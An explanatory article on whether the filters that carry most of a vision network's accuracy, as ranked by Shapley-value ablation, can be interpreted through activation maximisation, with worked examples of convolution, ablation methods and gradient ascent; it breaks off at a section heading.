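# Whether the filters that matter most for a vision network's accuracy are interpretable, and what activation maximisation shows about them

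## What a filter is, and why researchers try to read the important ones

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning system, used mostly for images, that slides many small learned pattern detectors, called filters, over a picture and combines their outputs. A large network has thousands of filters. Training sets their values without an engineer choosing what they detect, and the resulting numbers mean little to a human reader. Since about 2009, researchers have tried to work out what individual filters do. They collect the photographs that make a filter respond most strongly, or compute an artificial picture that does so (activation maximisation), and then propose a meaning such as "vertical stripes" or "dog faces".

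Later work measured how much a network's accuracy depends on each filter, which gave researchers a way to choose which filters to interpret. In at least one well-known network, accuracy depends very heavily on a couple of dozen filters. It is much less clear whether those filters have meanings a person can state, or whether activation maximisation images would reveal them. Much of the evidence dates from 2018 to 2021 and concerns networks from that period or earlier.

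### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns one score for each category on a fixed list. The photograph enters as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, the notes for Stanford's computer vision course CS231n, describes a typical first-layer filter as a block of weights 5 pixels wide, 5 pixels tall and 3 colours deep. The network lays this block over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant. It then moves the block along and repeats these steps until it has covered the image, an operation called convolution.

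A filter with the weights 1, 0, −1 can slide along a row of pixels with the brightness values 9, 9, 9, 2, 2. The weighted sum over the first three pixels is 9 − 9 = 0. At each of the next two positions, it is 9 − 2 = 7. So the filter outputs zero where brightness is constant and a high number where bright turns to dark. On the mirrored row 2, 2, 9, 9, 9, the sums are −7, −7 and 0. Most networks then replace negative numbers with zero (the "ReLU" step), so the output is zero for an edge that runs from dark to bright.

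A filter's activation at a position is the number it outputs there, and its feature map, which some papers call an "activation map" or "channel", is the grid of its activations over the whole image. A filter uses the same weights at every position, which keeps the total number of weights manageable. The first layer of AlexNet, the network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, has 96 filters with 363 weights each, and each filter produces a feature map of 55 by 55 numbers. Researchers also speak of a filter's activation for an entire image, meaning either the average or the maximum of its feature map. The choice can change which images rank highest, since a faint texture across the image raises the average, while a small, sharp object raises the maximum.

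Filters in the next layer slide over the stack of feature maps from the layer before, and each one spans the full stack. A filter that is 3 by 3 in width and height and spans 20 feature maps therefore has 180 weights. These weights apply to the outputs of other filters rather than to colours, so they can't be printed as a tiny colour image that shows a slanted edge or a blob, as a first-layer filter's weights can. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, observed that most visualisation work had stayed in the first layer for this reason. To learn about a deeper filter, researchers have to look at the images that activate it.

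Deeper filters also draw on a larger part of the image. The region of the original image that can affect a filter's activation at one position is called its receptive field. With three layers of 3-by-3 filters, the field is 3 by 3 pixels in the first layer, 5 by 5 in the second and 7 by 7 in the third. Pooling layers make the field grow faster by shrinking the feature map, and a common version keeps only the largest number in each 2-by-2 block. By the late layers, a filter can respond to something as large as a face. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a Google network whose layers detect first edges, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

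Most of the older networks end with a few fully connected layers, in which every unit takes every number from the previous layer as input. The last of these layers produces the class scores. The network's answer is the class with the highest score, and its accuracy is the share of test images for which that answer matches the label. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to bring the scores into line with the labels, but nobody specifies what a filter in the middle of the network should detect.

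### The networks and the datasets

Nearly all the images in this literature come from two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and Places365. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest based on ImageNet. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), the usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including animals, plants, foods and tools, with over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Places365 has 365 classes of scene, such as airfields and ski resorts, but no labels for the objects in them.

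The networks that come up most often are these:

- AlexNet (2012) has five convolutional layers and made convolutional networks popular in computer vision.
- VGG-16 is a plain stack of 13 convolutional layers and 3 fully connected ones.
- Inception is a family of Google networks that run filters of several sizes side by side; GoogLeNet is the first version and Inception-v3 a later one.
- ResNet, from Microsoft Research Asia, adds the input of each block of layers back to the block's output, which makes very deep networks easier to train.
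- Vision transformers cut the image into patches and pass information between the patches through a mechanism called attention, so they mostly lack sliding filters, and researchers inspect single neurons or combinations of neurons instead.

### Choosing which filters to look at

Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters before its final scoring layer. At one minute per filter, a person would need about seven working weeks to look at them all, and a minute is a short time to work out what a set of strange pictures has in common. Researchers have therefore had to choose which filters to study, and for years they had little method for choosing.

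Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine strongest responses for a random subset of feature maps in each layer. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) has an appendix with pictures for every channel of GoogLeNet, but its main text argues from a small number of examples, and its closing list of unsolved problems includes finding out which units are most meaningful. A review of the field, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), called it a major limitation that interpretations were subjective and typically relied on visual inspection by the people who had invented the method. Barez, Wu and colleagues also write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that early researchers examined neurons by hand and reported qualitative findings.

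Filters picked by eye because they look good may not be typical of the rest. That worry is reasonable, though *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) found only a small and statistically insignificant advantage for hand-picked filters in a test of how well people could use the pictures. The test had ten participants, so it could have missed a modest difference. A random sample represents the filters more fairly, but almost all of the filters in it will be ones the network can do without.

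Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated how much each filter contributes to the accuracy of Inception-v3 on ImageNet. They used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a filter's effect over all the orders in which filters could be added to the network. They then silenced filters without retraining the network. Silencing 20 random filters left the accuracy unchanged, but silencing the 10 with the highest Shapley values cut it from 74% to 38%, and silencing the top 20 cut it to 8%. They suggest that these critical filters are the natural ones to visualise and interpret.

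### The argument in four premises

It is an attractive suggestion. If so much hangs on 20 filters, a person could study all 20 in an afternoon, and Ghorbani and Zou say that interpreting the critical ones "provides more systematic insights into how the network functions". Spelled out, the reasoning needs four premises:

1. A few filters carry much of the network's accuracy.
2. The images that excite a filter most show what it responds to.
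3. That response has a meaning that lets a person predict the filter's activation on new images.
4. The meaning explains why the filter matters.

The conclusion is that reading a few filters tells us how the network works.

The Inception-v3 figures support premise 1, but "carry" could mean either that the network needs these filters or that they are nearly enough by themselves. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a VGG-16 that classifies scenes from Places365, and ranked the 512 filters of its last convolutional layer by their importance for the class "ski resort". When they removed the top 20, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%, but its accuracy over all 365 classes hardly changed. When they kept those 20 and removed the other 492,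 accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, but accuracy over all classes fell from 53.3% to 2.1%. So a few filters can be nearly enough to recognise one class but far too few to classify all 365. The Inception-v3 result shows that the network fails without its top 20 filters, but not that those 20 account for most of its accuracy by themselves.

Some direct evidence supports premise 2. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image with a grey square and measured the activity of one late feature map. The activity dropped sharply when the square hid the region that their visualisation had picked out. But the strongest responses are only the top end of a filter's range. Borowski and colleagues note the criticism that a pattern which raises a filter to, say, 70% of its maximum may never appear among the extreme images.

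Borowski and colleagues also tested premise 3 in an experiment. They showed people images that excite a GoogLeNet filter, then asked which of two new photographs would excite it as well. People chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% of the time after seeing natural ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was deliberately easy, because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the filter's activation range and participants could succeed by matching one picture to another without being able to say what the filter detects. Some filters also have no single meaning. Olah and colleagues show one in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and cars. In 2026, Barez and colleagues treated such mixtures as common and reported that the field had increasingly moved from single neurons to other units of analysis, such as directions across many neurons.

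The ski-resort filters are close to the best evidence one could hope for in support of premise 4. The four most important ones detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, and silencing them lowers the accuracy for ski resorts to 64.0%. What these filters detect seems to explain why they matter, because a person would look for the same things. This case may not be typical, since many critical filters may have no such obvious link to the task.

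Premises 2 to 4 have to hold for the same filters that premise 1 selects, but much of the evidence for these premises comes from filters chosen at random or for their looks. Bau and colleagues found that filters important to many classes match nameable concepts more closely than the rest. But Borowski and colleagues cite 2018 work by Morcos and colleagues which suggests that easily understood units play a smaller role in a network. If Morcos and colleagues are right about the filters that matter most, good readings of the other filters will not support the conclusion.

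### How much it matters, what excites it, what it means

People easily confuse three questions about a filter, whose answers can differ widely. Suppose, as an invented example, that the nine images that activate a late filter in an ImageNet classifier most strongly are all photographs of hamsters in cages, and a reader labels the filter a "hamster detector".

Cribs, radiators and shopping carts appear further down the ranking, at middling activations. An empty cage activates the filter, while a hamster on a lawn leaves it at zero. The filter detects thin bars that are close together. The hamsters appeared because the sharpest close-up photographs of thin bars in this dataset happen to be of pets.

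Now suppose we silence the filter. Accuracy on hamsters does not change, since plenty of other filters detect fur and ears, but accuracy on shopping carts falls from 80% to 55%. Averaged over 1,000 classes, that is a loss of only 0.025 percentage points, so a ranking of filters by their effect on overall accuracy would never single this one out, while a ranking by their effect on shopping carts might put it first. The filter responds most strongly to caged hamsters, represents closely spaced bars, and matters for recognising shopping carts. All three descriptions are correct, but it is hard to infer the other two from any one of them.

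Real filters show similar mismatches. Olah and colleagues describe a GoogLeNet unit whose synthetic image looks like the top of a dog's head. More varied synthetic images, and then real photographs, pointed to fur texture instead, and one photograph that activated the unit showed a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's test images, the strongest late feature map responded to the text on a car, yet the network's score for the correct class depended most on the wheel. This is a single image, and they covered parts of the picture rather than silencing filters, so it shows only that the strongest feature map can respond to something other than what most affects the score. Among the filters that Ghorbani and Zou found critical for the class "dumbbell", one responds to people with their arms visible. They suggest as a likely explanation that arms and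 dumbbells tend to appear together in photographs, which fits earlier findings by others.

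## How a filter's contribution to accuracy is measured

Researchers measure a filter's contribution by silencing it and testing how much the network's accuracy drops. The drop depends on what they put in the filter's place, which other filters are still working, and which kind of accuracy they test, so no filter has a single contribution that holds for every purpose.

### What replaces a silenced filter

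The next layer takes input from every filter, so a researcher who silences one has to replace its output with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with zero at every position, as Bau and colleagues did in their ski-resort experiment. Mean ablation replaces it with the filter's average output over a set of images. Ghorbani and Zou used this method, although they call it "zeroing out". Either way, the output no longer varies with the image, so it carries no information about what the image shows.

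Mean ablation and zero ablation can give very different results. Suppose a filter's output stays between 4 and 6 for nearly every image, and a filter in the next layer adds this number to its other inputs and subtracts 5. Under mean ablation, the second filter's sum changes by at most about 1 on nearly every image. Under zero ablation, its sum falls by about 5 on every image, probably to below zero, and the ReLU step then sets its output to zero. The researcher then attributes to the first filter a loss of accuracy that comes partly from switching off the second. If a filter's output is zero on most images, its average is close to zero anyway, so the choice of method matters much less.

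Ghorbani and Zou did not retrain the network after silencing filters, because retraining it for every combination would have taken far too much computation. Their measurements show what a finished network depends on, which can be much more than the task requires. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed a quarter of the filters in one layer of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, and then retrained the network. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. After one pass through the training images, accuracy was within 1 percentage point of its original level. Even with about 80% of the layer's filters removed, it recovered to within 4 points. They did not select the filters by importance, and critical ones may be harder to replace.

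### Why removing one filter at a time misses redundancy

The simplest way to rank filters is to remove them one at a time and record each drop in accuracy. This method, called leave-one-out, gives a low score to any filter whose job another filter can do. Meyes and colleagues showed this in a small network for reading handwritten digits, with 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing both units of one pair made the network misread more than half of the images of one digit, but it read those same images correctly with either unit in place.

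Leave-one-out also does badly in large networks. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, studied a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters. They silenced random groups of 5% of the filters, over 1,100 at a time, and recorded the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes. Predictions made by adding up the effects of silencing each filter alone had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual results. When they instead fitted a score for each filter to the results of silencing 100,000 random groups, the correlation on new groups was 0.65.

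### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a team's winnings among its members. Ghorbani and Zou treat the filters as the team and the network's performance as the winnings. If we start with every filter silenced and switch them on one by one in a random order, each filter gets credit for the change in performance it causes. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

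The same quantity can be written as a sum over sets of filters:

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here n is the number of filters and V(S) is the performance when only the filters in the set S are working. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out filter i. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S, and dividing by it gives each size equal weight.

Ghorbani and Zou chose this formula because it has three properties:

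- **Zero contribution:** a filter that never changes performance, whichever others are working, gets a value of zero.
- **Symmetry:** two filters get the same value if either could replace the other in every combination.
- **Additivity:** if a performance measure is the sum of two others, a filter's value for it is the sum of its values for those two.

It is the only formula with these properties whose values also add up to the performance of the whole network. (Strictly, they add up to the whole network's performance minus that of a network with every filter silenced, which on ImageNet is close to zero.)

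A network with three filters shows the difference from leave-one-out. A and B are redundant, so either one alone gives an accuracy of 0.6 and so do both together. C adds 0.2 regardless of the others. The full network therefore has an accuracy of 0.8. Three filters can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
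| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | **0.3** | **0.3** | **0.2** |
| **Leave-one-out score** | **0** | **0** | **0.2** |

Leave-one-out ranks C first and gives A and B scores of zero, although removing both would eliminate most of the network's accuracy. Removing the two filters with the highest Shapley values, A and B, reduces accuracy to 0.2. Removing the two with the highest leave-one-out scores, C and either A or B, leaves it at 0.6. Leave-one-out is better, though, for finding the single filter whose removal lowers accuracy most, because removing only C lowers it by 0.2 and removing only A has no effect. A filter with a high Shapley value can therefore be one whose removal alone would not reduce accuracy.

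Because interchangeable filters share credit, each can also rank low even when they matter a lot together. If the network had four interchangeable filters instead of two, each would get 0.15 and C would rank first with 0.2, even though the four together would still account for 0.6. So a list of the top 20 filters may leave out something the network does with many similar filters.

### Estimating the values for 17,216 filters

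The number of possible sets of filters in Inception-v3 has more than 5,000 digits. Nobody can test every set, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated the filters' values with three shortcuts.

The method began by sampling random orders in which to silence the filters. For each order, it started with the full network, silenced the filters one after another and measured accuracy after each step on a random batch of 128 images. The drop in accuracy when a filter is silenced is one sample of that filter's contribution, and the average of many samples approaches the true value.

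They also stopped each run early. Inception-v3 is practically useless once about 10% of its filters have been removed at random, and removing more makes almost no difference. So when accuracy fell below a threshold (20% in one appendix, 10% in another), they gave all the remaining filters in that order a contribution of zero without testing them. Stopping early made the computation about ten times faster.

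The last shortcut is a rule from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of many slot machines without wasting money on the rest. To find the top 100 filters, Ghorbani and Zou kept a running estimate of each filter's value, with upper and lower confidence bounds. They stopped sampling a filter once both bounds were above or both were below the 100th-largest estimate. They checked the rule on SqueezeNet, a small network with 2,976 filters that they had trained to tell gender from photographs of faces. The rule needed 8.7% as many samples as plain random sampling, and the rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.988. For Inception-v3, the whole computation took 21 hours on 100 machines.

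Although the values are averaged over all orders, nearly all the credit comes from networks with at least 90% of their filters working, because smaller networks score close to zero whichever filter is added. The estimates are also too coarse to rank ordinary filters. An accuracy of 74% shared among 17,216 filters averages about 0.00004 per filter, which is less than the algorithm's error tolerance of 0.0001. The algorithm can identify the few filters far above that average, which is what Ghorbani and Zou designed it to do.

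### What happened when they removed the top filters

Removing the top 20 filters, about 0.1% of the network's filters, cut Inception-v3's accuracy to 8%, and removing the top 30 cut it to the level of guessing. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the filters' values on one half of ImageNet's validation images and measured these drops on the other half, so the drops were not limited to the images used to estimate the values.

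The control with 20 random filters did no harm, which shows that the choice of filters matters. However, many of the top 100 filters are in early layers, so a random draw also differs from the critical set in its distribution across layers. Drawing the random filters from the same layers as the critical ones would have been a stricter test.

Ghorbani and Zou compared their method with neuron conductance, a method without ablation that Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed in 2018. Neuron conductance fades an image in from a blank one in small steps. At each step, it uses gradients (the rates at which one number changes when another changes slightly) to calculate how much of the change in a class score passes through a given filter. Adding up the steps gives the filter's share in that prediction. Ghorbani and Zou averaged these shares over 100 random images. To reduce accuracy to the level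 of guessing, they had to remove about twice as many filters when they chose them by conductance as when they used their own method. The computing time was similar, at 19 hours.

The test slightly favoured Shapley values, because it removed filters and Shapley values are computed from removals, whereas conductance is meant to explain individual predictions. But Shah and colleagues later found that conductance also predicted the results of group removals poorly in a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They were promoting a rival method, but had no stake in Shapley values. Conductance therefore seems to be a poor predictor of what happens when filters are removed.

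Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter to a single class. They measured performance as the share of that class's images that the network labels correctly, and excluded the 20% of filters that contribute most to overall accuracy. In their results for carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells, removing the top 40 filters for a class sharply reduced the network's ability to recognise it but left overall accuracy intact. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values also did more damage than removing those ranked highest by three simpler methods, which used the size of a filter's weights, the strength of its responses, and leave-one-out.

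For each class, Ghorbani and Zou computed the values from only 25 images and tested the removals on another 25, so each test image changes the measured accuracy by 4 percentage points. For carousels, accuracy was 20% (5 images correct) after removing the top 10 filters by Shapley value, and 64% (16 images correct) after removing the top 10 by conductance. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the percentages are imprecise. A different 25 carousels might also have produced a different list of filters.

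Results from another network support the general pattern. Shah and colleagues used the scores they had fitted to the effects of removing groups of filters to choose 8 of the 22,720 filters in their ResNet-50. Silencing these 8 cut accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without lowering overall accuracy. They got similar results for folding chairs, military uniforms and revolvers by silencing 15 filters for each class.

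Such concentration could result from how these networks are trained. Ghorbani and Zou tested this with dropout, a training method that switches off random units at every step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one. They trained a second SqueezeNet in which each filter had a 50% chance of being off. Its accuracy was 95%, compared with 98% for the original. Its filters' Shapley values were closer to zero, and it lost less accuracy when its top filters were removed. It could also lose almost half of its filters, starting with those with the lowest values, without much harm. But removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance. So dropout reduces the network's dependence on its top filters but doesn't eliminate it, at least in this small network.

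### A contribution is always to some particular measure

Because of additivity, a filter's value for overall accuracy on ImageNet is the average of its values for the 1,000 classes. A filter like the hypothetical shopping-cart one therefore ranks very low overall.

The ranking of filters depends on the measure used. Ghorbani and Zou studied adversarial attacks, which alter an image too slightly for a person to notice but make the network misclassify it. Their measure was the attack's success rate minus the network's accuracy on unaltered images. Filters' values on this measure had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with their values for accuracy. When Ghorbani and Zou silenced the 16 filters with the highest values on this measure, the attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knew about the change could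 still design a new attack that worked.

Ghorbani and Zou read the low correlation as a sign that filters interact differently on altered images. Part of the low correlation may come from how vulnerability is measured. The measure subtracts accuracy, so by additivity each filter's vulnerability value has its accuracy value subtracted from it, which tends to lower the correlation between the two. The correlation of 0.3 may therefore understate how much the filters that help an attacker have in common with those that help accuracy.

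A filter's contribution can also be negative, and it depends on which images and classes are used to measure accuracy, so a claim that a filter is "important" should name the measure. Ghorbani and Zou tested their gender classifier on a set of faces balanced by gender and skin colour, and silenced the filters that lowered its accuracy on that set. Accuracy for Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, while performance on the original set of faces fell slightly. In the digit network that Meyes and colleagues studied, removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved the recognition of fives by 5.7 points.

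### Whether damage shows importance

Removing a filter can ruin a network even if the filter did little useful work, because the value substituted for its output can itself cause harm. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes between "deletion" and "spoofing". Deletion is the loss of information that later layers needed. Spoofing happens when the substitute value acts as false information. It may make the network treat one input as if it were another, or it may combine with the other outputs into a pattern that never occurred in training and that later layers have not learned to handle.

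Only the damage from deletion, the loss of the filter's information about the input, measures how much the network used the filter. To isolate that damage, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces the filter's output, a method they call optimal ablation. Every constant deletes the same amount, because no constant carries any information about the input. If zero or the mean does more damage than the best constant, all the extra damage must come from spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later layers.

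Researchers measured the difference in GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences that it has to complete with the right person's name. They judged each method's rankings against those of a more careful method, which replaces a component's output with the output it produces when the same sentence has different names.

| Method | Substitute value | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with the careful method |
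|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean ablation | average output | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal ablation | constant that does the least damage | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing. The methods also ranked the components differently, which matters more for choosing which ones to study. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) likewise reports that zero ablation was too aggressive, since a stripped-down language model had to keep more of its components to perform well. The two-thirds and nine-tenths figures come from a language model on one narrow task, so they may not hold for image classifiers.

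Shah and colleagues warn that "ablation is not removal", because it pushes the network's activations away from their usual range. To test how much the method mattered, they halved the outputs of filters in a ResNet-18 instead of setting them to zero. The filters' scores were similar, and scores from halving also predicted the results of zeroing. This suggests that filter rankings don't depend much on the method, at least when the choice is between zeroing and halving.

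*Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) gives more reason to worry. It studies pruning, in which engineers delete many of a network's weights to make it smaller. Modern vision networks usually contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a stored average from each filter's output and divide by a stored measure of its spread. Deleting weights makes the outputs vary less, but the stored numbers stay the same, so the variation shrinks from layer to layer. If each of 25 layers keeps 90% of the variance, only about 7% is left at the end. The final outputs then hardly differ between images. One heavily pruned network classified over 99% of the images as the same class.

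Saikumar and Varghese deleted the smallest 80% of the weights in ResNeXt-101, a large relative of ResNet, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell to about 4%. They then recalculated the stored averages and spreads from 6,400 training images, without changing the remaining weights, and accuracy rose to 78.9%. Outdated averages and spreads had caused nearly all the apparent damage. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) found the same problem in networks that detect intrusions into computer systems, though in some of the more severe cases recalculating these statistics recovered only 44% to 65% of the lost performance.

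Inception-v3 also uses batch normalisation. Mean ablation keeps a filter's average output but removes all of the variation, so it protects the stored mean and not the stored variance. Silencing 20 filters is a far smaller intervention than deleting 80% of all weights, and the random control shows that silencing filters does not automatically do this kind of harm. But a filter with large, variable outputs that feed into many others could get a high Shapley value partly because removing it disrupts the layers after it. Ghorbani and Zou do not report the accuracy after removing the top 20 filters and then recalculating the stored means and variances, a test that would take little compute. If accuracy stayed near 8%, the case that these filters carry essential information would be much stronger. If most of the lost accuracy returned, many "critical" filters would matter mainly because removing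 them makes the stored values wrong, and a picture of what activates them would not explain their importance.

### Large weights as a shortcut

Engineers have often estimated importance from the size of the weights, which takes much less computation. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this method on LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Although the title refers to neurons, they ranked individual weights, and a single filter may contain hundreds or thousands of them. They ranked the weights once by size and once by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings shared at most about 25% of their weights, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

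Chen and colleagues also deleted groups of weights and retrained the networks. Accuracy did not recover after they deleted the largest tenth of the weights. When they deleted narrower bands within that tenth, the two ResNets recovered almost fully from the loss of every band except one around the largest 0.1%. Chen and colleagues give no error estimates. They note that the overlap figures are most reliable for LeNet, the smallest of the three networks, because zeroing one weight in a large network changes accuracy very little.

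Small weights are mostly safe to remove, but it doesn't follow that large ones are critical. Saikumar and Varghese compared deleting the smallest weights with more elaborate methods that estimate each weight's effect on errors. These methods improved accuracy by at most 2% over deleting the smallest weights, while deleting weights at random did far worse. For whole filters, the most direct evidence is Ghorbani and Zou's comparison on four classes, where removing filters with large weights did less damage than removing those with high Shapley values. Meyes and colleagues found that the more a unit's weights had changed during training in their digit networks, the more its removal tended to hurt accuracy.

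### Evidence from later networks

The collapse after 20 or 30 removals is known mainly from the two networks that Ghorbani and Zou tested. Later researchers have tended to use Shapley values for other purposes. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) uses them to decide which parts of convolutional networks, including a ResNet-50, to remove. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) starts from the same properties and uses the values to select neurons in networks that learn several tasks in sequence. These uses show that researchers find the ranking helpful, but they don't replicate the Inception-v3 result.

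The closest independent evidence comes from Shah and colleagues. They confirmed that ResNet-50's accuracy on a single class can depend on a few filters, but they did not look for a small set whose removal would make the whole network fail. They also found that silencing a random 15% of components cut accuracy substantially in their two ResNets but not in their vision transformer, where a component was one row of a weight matrix rather than a filter. The transformer might still depend on a few dozen units, which a test on random groups can't rule out.

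## How activation maximisation makes a picture for a filter

The obvious way to find out what makes a critical filter respond is to search a dataset for the photographs that excite it most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) described two drawbacks of this approach in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Someone has to work out what the photographs have in common, and often only part of a photograph causes the response, with no easy way to tell which part. They proposed computing an image from scratch instead, and called the technique activation maximisation.

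### The objective and the steps

Training adjusts a network's weights to fit a set of images. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, give the goal in a general form:

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here x is an image, a(x) is the filter's activation for it, and R(x) is a penalty that is large for unrealistic images. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts, and x* is the image that makes the quantity in brackets highest. Instead of using a penalty, Erhan and colleagues compared only images of the same length, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without a penalty or a restriction like this, turning up the contrast could often raise the activation without end.

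Nobody can test every possible image, so the method improves one image in small steps, a procedure known as gradient ascent:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run it through the network and record the filter's activation.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the activation would change if that pixel's value rose slightly.
4. Change every pixel in proportion to its gradient: x ← x + η × gradient, where η is a small number that sets the step size.
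5. Apply the limit. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to the average length of the images in their dataset.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the activation hardly rises any more.

With a penalty instead of a limit, step 3 uses the gradient of the whole quantity in brackets and step 5 drops out.

### A filter with an exact answer

Activation maximisation has an exact solution for a first-layer filter before the ReLU step. For example, if a 3-by-3 filter has three identical rows, (1, 0, −1), its activation on a patch is the sum of the patch's left column minus the sum of its right column. Pixel values here are differences from average brightness, so a negative value means darker than average.

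If we treat the filter and the patch as lists of nine numbers, the activation equals the filter's length times the patch's length times the cosine of the angle between them. Among patches of length 1, the one that points in the same direction as the filter therefore gives the highest activation. Six of the nine weights are 1 or −1 and the rest are zero, so the filter's length is √6. The best patch is the filter divided by √6, with 0.41 in the left column, 0 in the middle and −0.41 on the right. Its activation is 6/√6 = √6, or about 2.45. As Erhan and colleagues put it, the best input for a first-layer unit is proportional to the filter itself.

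Gradient ascent finds this patch from almost any start because the gradient at every point is the list of weights. If we start with a patch whose centre pixel is 1 and whose other pixels are 0, the activation is 0. With a step size of 0.5, and rescaling to length 1 after each step, the activation rises to 1.90, then 2.34, then 2.43. A penalty of λ times the squared length leads to the same pattern, and λ affects only its contrast.

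### Why deeper filters have no such guarantee

Suppose a filter in the second layer takes input from two first-layer filters, the one above and its mirror image, each followed by a ReLU step. It adds the first output to twice the second. A patch that goes from bright to dark then gives 2.45, and one that goes from dark to bright gives 4.90. If the random start leans slightly towards bright-to-dark, the ReLU step sets both the mirrored filter's output and its gradient to zero, so the ascent climbs to 2.45 and stops. It has reached a local optimum, an image that no small change can improve although a better one exists elsewhere. A filter in a late layer depends on a great many ReLU steps that can block the gradient in this way.

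Erhan and colleagues tested how much the starting image matters by running the method from nine random starts for each unit. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This surprised them, and they wrote that either they had been consistently lucky or the units did have one main peak. But their networks were small, trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and natural-image patches of 12 by 12, and the deepest units they examined were in the third layer. Agreement between nine starts can't rule out a higher peak that all nine missed. In larger networks, one unit can have several very different peaks, so some later methods produce several pictures per unit.

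### What to maximise

A filter has an activation at every position, so the researcher has to choose what to maximise. If the target is the activation at one position, only the pixels in that position's receptive field have a nonzero gradient, so the pattern fills that region and the rest of the image stays random.

The usual target is the whole channel, meaning the filter's activations at all positions together. Olah and colleagues made most of their pictures this way. Because every position counts, the pattern tends to repeat across the image. A picture full of eyes therefore doesn't show that many eyes are needed to activate the filter, since one may be enough at any given position. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies this target to vision transformers by summing one hidden unit's activation over all image patches.

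Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied activation maximisation to the class scores of a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They subtracted a penalty on the image's squared length from the score, started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result. They maximised a class's raw score rather than its probability, which the network computes from all the scores together. If three classes all have a score of 2, each has a probability of 33%. Lowering the other two scores to −2 raises the first class's probability to 96% without changing its score. An image that maximises the probability may therefore show mainly the absence of other classes. Olah and colleagues also got better pictures from raw scores, but suggested that probabilities may simply be harder to optimise.

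Researchers can also search for the picture that makes a filter's activation as low as possible. For the edge filter above, the result is the mirrored edge, with an activation of −2.45. In a network with ReLU steps, later layers receive zero for both this edge and a blank patch, so the picture may show a distinction that the rest of the network never uses.

Deep Dream, which Google researchers introduced in 2015, targets a whole layer by maximising the sum of the squares of its activations. The gradient of a square is twice the activation, so a filter with an activation of 4 influences the image twice as much as an equally sensitive filter with an activation of 2. Patterns that are already faintly present grow fastest. When the procedure starts from a photograph instead of noise, it exaggerates whatever the layer's filters already detect there, but the result doesn't show which filter produced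 which pattern.

### Why unconstrained ascent produces noise

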